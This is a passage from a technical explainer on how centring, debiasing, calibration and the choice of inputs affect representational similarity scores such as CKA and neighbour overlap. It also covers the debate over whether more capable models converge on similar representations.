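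Bangachev and colleagues drew ten random samples of 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and compared all 435 pairs of representations before and after centring and rescaling. Nearest-neighbour overlap rose for every pair. They repeated the comparison on two other collections of captioned images and with seven other measures, including CKA and debiased CKA, and found improvement for nearly all combinations of models and measures.

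The study presents the sizes of these gains as coloured grids without numbers, and does not discuss whether any model's closest match changed. Scores can rise for every pair without changing the ranking. The study therefore shows that the combined procedure consistently makes models look more alike, but not that it changes which models look most alike.

Since CKA already centres the activations, its change must come from the second scaling. After the average is subtracted, some inputs lie far from the origin and others close to it. CKA gives the distant inputs more weight because their dot products are larger. Scaling all activations to unit length puts every input at the same distance from the origin, so inputs close to the average count as much as distant ones.

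This can push CKA in either direction. Here are three more made-up models whose activations already average zero:

| Input | Model S | Model T | Model U |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Second | −3, 0 | −1, 0 | −3, 0 |
| Third | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Fourth | 0, −1 | 0, −3 | −1, 0 |

S and T arrange the inputs in the same four directions but disagree about which are far from the average. S and U agree on the two distant inputs but put the other two in different directions. Scaling each activation to unit length changes CKA as follows:

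| Models | CKA before scaling | CKA after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| S and T | 0.22 | 1 |
| S and U | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Model S's closest match changes from U to T, although the data are centred in both columns, so rescaling alone can reverse a ranking. It also means that the rise in CKA across nearly all of Bangachev and colleagues' pairs is an empirical result about those models, not a mathematical guarantee. One possible explanation is that the models agree more on the directions of inputs than on the inputs' distances from the average.

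Holmström and colleagues applied almost the same procedure and saw almost no effect. They used a score called interlingual local overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model mixes languages. For each token, they found the five nearest neighbours by cosine and counted how many other languages those neighbours came from. They computed the score with and without subtracting the average activation. Because cosine doesn't depend on length, subtracting the average here is equivalent to centring and then rescaling. Over 21 models, the score changed by only 0.003 on average, even though the cosines between random activations were very high.

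The results probably differ because the two studies counted different things. Bangachev and colleagues checked whether two models choose the same individual neighbours. The language-mixing score describes a single model and depends only on the neighbours' languages, so it can stay the same even if every neighbour is replaced by another token in the same language. A long average activation is therefore not enough to show that centring will change a particular score.

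In the same study, linear CKA between languages ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across the 21 models and had almost no relation to how well a model's skills transferred from English to other languages. Holmström and colleagues attribute the narrow range to the direction that all activations share. But they centred every neuron before computing CKA, so a constant shift could not have raised any of these scores. A few directions with very large variance could still dominate CKA after centring, but their figures do not clearly support that explanation either, since a model whose variance was concentrated in 20 directions and one whose variance was spread across 1,702 both scored 0.66.

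### Text length and average cosine similarity

Many studies of language models use a simpler measure than CKA. They average the activations of all the tokens in each text (mean pooling) and take the cosine between the averages for two texts. Mitra and Kumar (2026) argue in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that a large component shared by the activations makes this cosine depend on the lengths of the texts.

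Their model treats each token's activation as the common average plus random variation. Averaging over n tokens leaves the common part unchanged and divides the typical size of the variation by √n. The result for a longer text is therefore closer to the common average, and has a higher cosine with the result for any other text. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

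1/√((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)),

where ρ is the squared length of a token's variation divided by the squared length of the common average. In Mitra and Kumar's simulation with random vectors, ρ is about 41. By this formula, two unrelated texts of 100 tokens each have an expected cosine of 0.71. If one of them has only 30 tokens, it falls to 0.55.

The formula also implies that text length makes the largest difference when the average is neither extremely long nor tiny, so a longer average doesn't always make the problem worse. If the average is extremely long, ρ is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1 for texts of any length. If the average is tiny, the cosine is close to 0 for texts of any realistic length.

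The researchers then tested real text. For 428 pairs of English and German sentences in Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the ratio of the two sentences' token counts explained 33% of the variance in the cosine but only 0.5% of the variance in CKA. For 442 English and French pairs, it explained 23% for the cosine and less than 0.1% for CKA.

On computer code, switching from cosine to CKA changed the sign of a result. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems with solutions in four languages and calculated how much closer Python was to each other language than the remaining languages were. With cosine in CodeLlama-7B, Python looked closer when the solutions had similar token counts, with a standardised coefficient of 0.86. With CKA, the coefficient was −0.37. Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python appeared to be a hub among programming languages because of the measure used.

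This is good evidence that text length can distort mean-pooled cosines, but it does not isolate the effect of centring, because the two measures differ in much more than centring. The cosine compares one averaged activation per text, while the CKA score compares the activations of individual tokens within a pair of texts, using only tokens that appear in both. A test of centring alone would compute the cosine between averaged activations with and without first subtracting the average over texts.

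The CKA scores may not have been centred. Mitra and Kumar print the short formula without a centring step and write that linear CKA is not translation-invariant, which is true only of the uncentred version. They also report that, for CodeLlama-7B, text length and two other properties together explained 13% of the variance with CKA and 30% with the RV coefficient. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) states in its definition that CKA and RV are the same quantity when the data are centred, so at least one of the two calculations must have departed from that definition.

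The scores for Mistral-7B are another reason for caution. The average CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less. Uncentred alignment would produce such scores if the common average were very long, and centred CKA could produce them if one shared token had an enormous activation that dominated both tables. Because the scores varied so little, their weak relationship with text length is little evidence that CKA would avoid the problem when there are real differences to measure.

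Diera and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Earlier studies had used raw similarities to place C-like languages or Go at the centre of the models' representations of code. Diera and colleagues subtracted the average activation before taking cosines, and compared only programs between 200 and 800 characters long. They found groups of similar languages, such as Python and Ruby, but the three models did not agree on a single centre. Because the researchers made both changes at once, and used different models and data from the earlier studies, the different conclusion cannot be attributed to centring alone.

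### The information in an average

The average activation may still be meaningful. The usual argument for discarding it is that the next layer can easily compensate for it. If a layer adds the same vector to every activation, the next layer can cancel the effect on its output by changing its bias, a constant it adds after multiplying by its weights. Two separately trained networks could therefore have very different averages and still compute the same outputs.

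In a Transformer, however, a normalisation step usually comes first and scales each activation to a roughly fixed length. The average then affects whether information about the strength of a signal survives. Suppose the topic neuron in models P and R outputs 2 instead of 1 for a prompt that is very clearly about bread. In R the activation changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), and scaling to unit length turns both into (0, 1), so the next layer receives the same input in both cases. In P the constant neuron preserves the difference. The activation changes from (2, 1) to (2, 2), and after scaling the topic neuron has the value 0.45 in the ordinary case and 0.71 in the clear one.

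ojorgensen proposes this as a reason why language models develop a long average in the first place. It is a guess that the author did not test, but the arithmetic holds whatever the reason. CKA between P and R is 1 on the original four prompts, even though a following normalisation step would treat the two models differently.

Parts of the activation that hardly change can also reflect what a model has learned about language in general. In the one-layer model mentioned above, the researchers found a persistent direction that translates into the overall frequencies of words in the training text. Such a component could help with every prediction but do little to distinguish prompts. A dominant common direction also doesn't seem to make models worse. Of the five families that Holmström and colleagues compared, the two with the best transfer between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the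 most anisotropic.

Cao and colleagues separated the average from the rest because they wanted to train language models with numbers stored in only four bits, which leaves very few possible values. A few extreme activations can then force all the others into a few coarse steps. Late in training, the average accounted for a median of about 95% of the squared size of the most extreme 0.1% of entries in deep layers. Their method subtracts the average, rounds the average and the remainder separately, multiplies both by the layer's weights and adds the results. They kept the average because its product with the weights is part of the layer's output.

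## Does centring remove similarity that arises by chance?

Centring does not remove similarity that arises by chance. Two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 300 rows for the prompts and 3,584 columns for the neurons (a realistic width for a language model), have a CKA of about 0.92. Centring makes almost no difference to such data. The score is high because there are too few prompts for the number of neurons.

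### How unrelated models get a high score

Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix K is the squared length of one activation, which is a sum of p squares and so is close to p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of unrelated numbers, which averages zero and has a typical size of √p. With 3,584 neurons, the diagonal entries are around 3,584, and the others are typically around 60 in size. The diagonal entries are large only because every prompt resembles itself, which is true in any model.

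Now multiply K and L entry by entry. The n diagonal products are all positive and close to p², while the off-diagonal products tend to cancel. The total is about np². For the size of each table, the diagonal squares add up to about np² and the roughly n² off-diagonal squares to about n²p. The score is therefore about

np²/(np² + n²p) = p/(p + n).

This sketch leaves out centring, but including it gives the same answer: the expected numerator and denominator for the centred tables still have the ratio p/(p + n). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an older approximation from statistics that comes to p/(p + n + 1) for models of equal width. For 3,584 neurons, the chance level falls slowly as the number of inputs grows:

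| Inputs | CKA of unrelated Gaussian representations |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 3,584 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

Many studies use about 1,000 inputs, as Bangachev and colleagues did.

Chance also inflates the scores of models that really are similar. If two Gaussian representations would have a CKA of c with unlimited inputs, the same reasoning gives about (p + cn)/(p + n) with n inputs and p neurons. For 300 prompts and 3,584 neurons, true scores from 0 to 1 become scores between 0.92 and 1, and a true score of 0.25 becomes 0.94. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as such representations get wider, whatever the true score.

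### Why real activations are usually inflated less

A few directions usually account for most of the variance in real activations, so a layer with thousands of neurons can behave like a much narrower one. The participation ratio measures this effective width as the squared trace of the centred table divided by the sum of the table's squared entries. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and d if the variance is split equally among d directions.

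Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the chance level in these terms. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activation for the bread recipe may end up paired with the other model's activation for the lock. Averaged over all possible shuffles, CKA is

√(PR₁ · PR₂)/(n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the two participation ratios. The reason is that averaging a centred table over all shuffles makes its diagonal entries equal and its off-diagonal entries equal, which leaves a multiple of H. For Gaussian data the formula gives about p/(p + n) again. If both models instead had a participation ratio of 20 on 300 prompts, the chance level would be only 0.07.

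Models A and C from the bread, cake and lock example show why the chance level matters. Their participation ratios are 1.6 and 1, so with three prompts the chance level is √1.6/2, or 0.63. Shuffling C's activations gives a CKA of 0.32 in a third of cases and 0.79 in the rest, so the actual score of 0.32 is the lowest that any pairing of these activations can produce.

### Debiased CKA

The standard remedy goes back to the definition of HSIC, which is an average over pairs of independently drawn inputs. A Gram matrix also contains n pairs in which an input meets itself. These do not belong in the average, and they are the source of most of the inflation. Song, Smola and colleagues derived an estimator without them in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012). The calculation has three steps:

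1. Set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero.
2. From every off-diagonal entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero.
3. Multiply the two resulting tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by n(n − 3).

The second step, U-centring, keeps the diagonal at zero, whereas ordinary double centring would fill it with new numbers. U-centring also uses different divisors so that every row and column still sums to zero. The result is an unbiased estimate of HSIC, meaning its average over many random samples of inputs equals the true value. The estimate requires at least four inputs.

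Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two U-centred tables. It is negative when the two models' representations are less similar than they would be, on average, with shuffled inputs.

In the previous example, models P and R divide the four prompts into two pairs by topic, and Q divides them by language. The only other division pairs the English bread prompt with the French lock prompt. Shuffling one model's prompts makes each of the three divisions equally likely. Ordinary CKA between two such models is 1 if their divisions match and 0 if they don't, so it averages 1/3. Debiased CKA is 1 if they match and −0.5 if they don't, so it averages 0.

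Shi and colleagues prove that this average is 0 in general, and that the typical size of a chance score with n prompts is √(2/(n(n − 3))). For 300 prompts this is about 0.005, however wide the models are.

### Tests on random numbers, brain recordings and noise

Kornblith and colleagues recommended the debiased version in an update to their paper, but researchers continued to publish work using ordinary CKA. To show the consequences, Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The approximation they quote predicts that ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

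They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. One set of recordings came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and covered 720 images. The other came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and covered 1,854. Each set included three participants. The researchers also repeated each comparison with the recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, and again with random numbers in place of the recordings.

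Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks, whether the recordings were real or shuffled. The shuffled scores equalled the real ones for MEG and were only slightly lower for MRI. Without the shuffled control, the rise could easily be mistaken for a finding about the brain. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data, slightly positive for the real MRI recordings, and showed no similarity for the real MEG recordings. The shuffled control is strong evidence that most of the ordinary score was unrelated to the images. The MEG result is weaker evidence that the networks and the recordings are unrelated, because noise in the recordings could hide a real relationship.

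Noise can raise ordinary CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung had the language model Qwen3-14B describe scenes from 1,024 captions, and compared its activations with an image model's activations for the matching pictures. Adding random noise to the language model's activations increased ordinary CKA, although the noise contained no information about the pictures. With added noise, debiased CKA fell when the captions matched the pictures, but not when the researchers shuffled the captions. The number of neurons stayed the same, so width alone cannot explain the increase in ordinary CKA. The participation ratio can explain it, because noise spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the chance level.

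### Missing neurons and the centred kernel distance

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA instead underestimates similarity when researchers record only some of the neurons. The numerator of CKA compares the neurons of one system with those of another, while the denominator compares the neurons within each system, including each neuron with itself. In a small sample of neurons, these self-comparisons carry too much weight and make the denominator too large.

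If both systems have a true participation ratio of γ and the researcher records q neurons from each, debiased CKA is too low by a factor of about 1 + (γ − 1)/q. In a simulation by Chun and colleagues, two systems had identical structure and a participation ratio of 300. With 200 neurons recorded from each, the formula gives a score of 0.40 instead of 1. Their estimator also leaves out pairs of a neuron with itself, and it recovered the true value even from small samples.

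Correcting for missing neurons matters most for brain recordings, where electrodes pick up a tiny fraction of the cells. In an AI model, a researcher can usually read every neuron in a layer, which leaves none to correct for. Applying the correction anyway changes the result. In simulations with a real shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found that the estimator that corrects for missing neurons stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA.

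Correcting both parts of the fraction still doesn't make CKA unbiased, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. This is their reason for studying the centred kernel distance (CKD), which avoids the division:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L).

Here K and L are Gram matrices divided by the number of neurons. Each term has an unbiased estimator, so their sum does too. Xiong and colleagues also limit how much the estimate can vary from sample to sample. With n inputs and with p and q neurons, its variance is at most

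C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q.

The smallest of the three numbers affects ε most. With 300 prompts and 3,584 neurons per model, doubling the prompts reduces ε by 43%, while doubling the neurons in both models reduces it by only 7%. The complexity of the inputs does not affect the rate, so the error shrinks as fast for natural images as for simple patterns. However, C depends on how extreme individual activations get, and the researchers did not try to find its smallest value. The bound therefore shows how fast the error shrinks but not how large it is in a given study. To estimate its size, the researchers recommend repeatedly resampling both the inputs and the neurons.

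Leaving out the division can change which model looks closest. Compare model A with model C and with a copy of A whose activations are all twice as large:

| Compared with model A | CKA | CKD² |
|---|---|---|
| A with doubled activations | 1 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.5 |

These figures use the simple formula without bias correction. By CKD, A is farther from an enlarged copy of itself than from a model that groups the prompts differently. Researchers could first scale every centred table to the same size, but the squared distance would then equal 2 − 2·CKA, which brings back the division that CKD leaves out. Whether sensitivity to scale is a drawback depends on the question. A difference in scale may mean very little between unrelated models, but it could be a real effect of training between a base model and its tuned version. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is generally better than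 CKA.

### Using shuffled inputs as a baseline

Shuffling can also correct measures for which nobody has derived an unbiased formula. Gröger and colleagues compute the score for the correctly paired inputs, then shuffle one model's inputs at least 200 times and compute it again each time. They pool all the scores and find a threshold τ, normally the 95th percentile. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

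(score − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. An observed CKA of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.93 becomes 0.29. On simulated data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

Calibration also corrects for a problem that debiasing does not. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers and take the maximum again after each shuffle, so the threshold accounts for choosing the highest of many scores.

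The method assumes that any pairing of inputs would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. This assumption fails when the prompts come in groups, such as several paraphrases of one request, so the shuffles then have to preserve the groups. Xiong and colleagues add that a baseline from shuffling does not correct for unrepresentative samples of inputs or neurons.

### Do stronger models converge?

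Calibration changed the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. As evidence, they reported that stronger language models had representations more similar to those of image models. But stronger models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both width and depth raise uncorrected similarity scores.

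Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with 204 pairs of language and image models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its highest similarity to an image model across layers:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
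| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The increase in similarity with capability weakened or vanished for measures that use all the distances, but remained for those based only on which inputs are neighbours. Chance has little effect on neighbour overlap. For k neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 for 10 neighbours here, regardless of width. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on shared neighbourhoods, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both kinds of measure, but CKA no longer clearly supported an increase with capability.

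*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical reply, takes the result as a sign that some of the reported convergence was spurious correlation. Other replies question the contrast between local and global structure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that neighbour overlap is local and CKA is global, but that CKA also uses exact distances, which neighbour overlap ignores. To separate these differences, they linked all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the connections that two models shared. This overlap still grew with capability after calibration. When they also required the distances to match, the trend weakened for both neighbours and trees.

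The trees may reflect less global structure than they seem to. A minimum spanning tree always connects each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these connections made up about 88% of those shared by the trees of language and image models. The overlap between trees therefore mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also dispute that calibration has ruled out global convergence. The threshold for a maximum over layers mostly follows the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that produced the highest real score. Suppose the best score rises from 0.60 in a small model to 0.65 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.50 because of some other layer. The calibrated score falls from 0.43 to 0.30. In four families of language models, the correlation between size and CKA with image models changed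 as follows:

| Family | Highest CKA across layers | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any model family. This is good evidence that the choice of layers affects the conclusion, but it is not good evidence that models converge globally. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, which the researchers had not expected.

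The two studies' results for debiased CKA also differ. Its chance level is zero in every layer, so calibration should barely affect it, and Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues reported a fall from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. They pooled all their models and used a capability ranking, while Shi and colleagues looked at size within each family. It is not clear that this explains such a large difference.

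The evidence from neighbours also has weaknesses. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before scaling them to unit length. When Shi and colleagues left out the capping for BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap at middle depth fell from 0.84 to −0.92, and the corresponding correlation for CKA fell from 0.70 to −1.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Koepke and colleagues, found that the overlap between language and image models falls sharply on large collections of images. Shi and colleagues also saw this with 10 neighbours, where the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. It remained above the level expected by chance, which fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to scale, since the ten nearest of 16,384 images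 are much closer together than the ten nearest of 256. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

Whether models become more similar as they become more capable is also a separate question from how similar they are now. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models using a form of RSA that can give more weight to nearby inputs. Agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods. This need not contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found their clearest evidence in neighbourhoods. Wu and Khosla note that global agreement can be stronger than local agreement without growing faster as models improve.

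## How does the choice of inputs change what centring leaves behind?

Centring subtracts a single average taken over all the inputs in the comparison. If the inputs fall into groups, such as recipes and lock-picking instructions, the differences between the groups remain. These differences can make up most of a CKA score, so the score depends heavily on which inputs the researcher chose.

### Variation between and within groups

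Every centred activation is the sum of two parts: its group's average minus the overall average, and the activation minus its group's average. Summed over all activations, the squared lengths of the first part give the variation between groups, and the squared lengths of the second part give the variation within groups. These two add up to all the variation that centring leaves.

Two more made-up models show how the first part can hide the second. Each of the eight prompts is about bread or locks, is written in English or French, and is polite or blunt.

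| Prompt | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Bread, English, polite | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bread, English, blunt | 2, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Bread, French, polite | 2, −1 | 2, 1 |
| Bread, French, blunt | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Lock, English, polite | −2, 1 | −2, 1 |
| Lock, English, blunt | −2, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Lock, French, polite | −2, −1 | −2, 1 |
| Lock, French, blunt | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |

Both models separate the topics with their first neuron. Within a topic, F separates the prompts only by language and G only by tone, so their outputs have nothing else in common. Across the full set of prompts, every neuron averages zero, so centring changes nothing and CKA is 16/17, or 0.94. On the four bread prompts alone, the first neuron always outputs 2, so centring removes it and CKA is 0. CKA is also 0 on the lock prompts alone.

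In both models, 80% of the variation lies between topics. CKA can be high even when that share is much smaller, because it gives extra weight to directions with a lot of variance. The table below gives the CKA of two models that agree on the topics but have unrelated variation within them. This within-topic variation either lies along one direction, as in F and G, or is spread evenly across ten directions.

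| Share of variation between topics | CKA, one direction within topics | CKA, ten directions within topics |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.99 |

If a prompt set has exactly two groups, such as harmful and harmless requests, the between-group parts of any two models' representations match perfectly under CKA, as long as both models separate the groups' averages at all. The only thing to compare is the distance between the two averages, and CKA does not depend on overall scale.

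To compare only the variation within groups, a researcher can subtract each group's own average instead of the overall one. For F and G, this gives 0 on all eight prompts. Computing CKA separately for each group also subtracts each group's own average. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of how language models learn artificial grammars, scored pairs of models on sequences from a whole grammar and then from one part of it. The two scores can differ even if the models treat each sequence the same way, because the two sets of sequences have different averages and different variation around them.

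### Image categories and dog breeds

In 2026, the Re-Align Workshop ran a contest to test how far the choice of images could lower CKA. Entrants had to pick 1,000 images on which about 141 image models would differ most, scored as 1 minus the average CKA over all pairs of models. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, the workshop paper on the winning entry, argues that a varied set of images would raise CKA, because every competent image classifier separates dogs from cars and furniture. The winners therefore used only images of canids, covering 118 dog breeds and seven kinds of wild canid.

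Their final set had an average CKA of about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the attempt ranked 72nd. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a workshop paper on the same work, concludes that CKA over many categories measures "shared task competence more than shared representation".

The reasoning is sound because it applies the arithmetic of models F and G to more categories. The contest result is weaker evidence for it. The winners started with 6,250 dog images and ran a long computer search for the 1,000 that gave the lowest CKA on 25 of the models. They report no score for randomly chosen dog images, or for the same search on images from many categories, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from restricting the images to dogs. The restriction also left some category structure, because dog breeds are separate categories in ImageNet, the image collection used to train many of these models to tell the breeds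 apart.

The same team won the contest's other track, which asked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA on a fixed set of images. The Re-Align Workshop's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that the team had expected vision transformers to win, but their search selected small convolutional networks, which scored 0.76 against a baseline of 0.56. They suggest that small models have little capacity to represent anything beyond the categories. That would fit the dog result, but they did not test it by splitting the scores into between-category and within-category parts. The programme committee reviewed these write-ups only lightly, according to the Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports*.

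Older evidence also supports this. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, shared about ten directions of variation. Ten category averages span nine directions after centring, so the categories could account for nearly everything the networks shared. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* warns of a similar effect in comparisons with the brain, where two systems that classify objects can easily get a high RSA score.

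The choice of images can also change which models look alike. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) computed CKA between 64 image models on 23 data sets and checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one data set were also the most similar on another. Similarities were most consistent for models trained without labels, and less so for classifiers and for models trained on images with captions. Pairs with middling average scores varied most across data sets. A ranking of models from a single data set may therefore not hold on others.

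### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Inputs can also resemble each other before any model processes them. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, and even a network with random weights will probably give them similar activations in its first layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed removing this shared similarity as well as the average. Their method has four steps:

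1. Compute a table K₀ of similarities between the raw inputs, using the same kernel as for the activations.
2. For each model's table K, find the multiple α of K₀ that fits it best by least squares. This is the sum of the products of matching entries of K₀ and K, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K₀.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K.
4. The remainder may no longer be a valid table of dot products, so set its negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale it. Then compute CKA from the two corrected tables.

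Their opening illustration used the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a pretrained one, and compared their similarity with that of the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10:

| Networks compared | CKA | After subtracting input similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
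| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Ordinary CKA rated the random pair as more similar, and the correction reversed the order. That example used only twenty images and one layer. In one of their larger tests, Cui and colleagues measured the share of trained network pairs that scored clearly higher than random pairs. Averaged over the network's blocks of layers, the share rose from 24% with CKA to 50% with the correction. In the third and fourth blocks, it rose from 0% to 100%. Beyond the fourth block, neither version distinguished the trained pairs from the random ones.

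The correction made the largest difference when each comparison used different data. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences, and compared each version with the original on sentences in the same language. They expected less similarity for languages further from English. The rank correlation between CKA and closeness to English was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it, although this is based on only four languages. They also tested whether image classifiers with similar representations had similar accuracy on distorted images. The correction barely changed this correlation, raising it from 0.139 to 0.145.

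Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) provide separate evidence of the underlying problem in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the early layers, even though the networks had very different image filters. The correction itself has had less influence. Ciernik and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues when noting that scores depend on the data set, but use CKA without the correction.

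Regressing out input similarity removes everything that input similarity can predict, including distinctions that both models learned and use. If the wording of the eight prompts separated bread from locks and nothing else, the correction would remove the topic neuron from F and G and lower their CKA from 0.94 to 0. The correction also assumes that input similarity simply adds to the similarity produced by the network, which Cui and colleagues consider less plausible in deep layers. They expect the correction to change little when all comparisons use the same kind of data. For text, the result also depends on how the researcher measures the similarity of two raw inputs.

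### Moving some of the points

Adding one vector to every activation leaves CKA at exactly 1. Adding it to only some of them can bring CKA close to 0, as Davari and colleagues prove. Suppose a fraction ρ of the inputs stay where they are and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, CKA between the old and new representations approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · (|m|²/v) · √PR,

where m is the average of the inputs that stayed (measured from the original overall average), v is the average squared length of the original centred activations and PR is their participation ratio. At large distances, the new table records almost nothing except which inputs moved. The limit therefore depends on how well the original representation already separated those inputs from the rest.

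For a single outlier that was originally at a typical distance from the average, the formula gives a CKA close to √PR/n. With 300 prompts and a participation ratio (PR) of 20, moving one prompt far enough would reduce CKA from 1 to about 0.015, even though the other 299 had not moved.

Davari and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using activations from the last layer before the output for 10,000 images. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations, then shifted the activations for all images in one category without crossing the classifier's boundaries. CKA quickly fell to about 0, while the classifier still got more than 90% of the images right. Shifting the activations for a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only over a much larger distance.

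In an artificial test with two clusters of 10,000 points each, moving one cluster lowered CKA to below 0.2 without changing any distance within either cluster. Gaussian CKA also fell, except when the bandwidth was a fifth of the median distance, which is narrow enough to capture only very local relationships.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. The distance between groups did change, and CKA measures distances. But a low score doesn't show that a model can no longer tell the groups apart. It doesn't even show that the next layer receives different information, since the shift has no effect on that layer if its weights are perpendicular to it. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores between their layers while keeping their outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell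 only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They do not reject CKA, and note that such changes may never arise in many applications.

Outliers can also raise CKA. If the same few inputs lie far from the rest in both representations, they dominate both tables, and the score is close to 1 however the other inputs are arranged. This happens in ordinary training. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) examined networks that are large relative to their training data, in which many successive layers have very high CKA with one another. The high scores came from one dominant direction of variation that all these layers shared. Davari and colleagues attribute the pattern to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics.

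### Which tokens count as inputs

With a language model, the researcher also has to decide what a row of the matrix X stands for. There are three common choices:

- **One token per prompt.** *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, uses the last token of each prompt and subtracts the average over prompts.
- **An average over the tokens of each prompt.** The centring step then subtracts the average of these averages.
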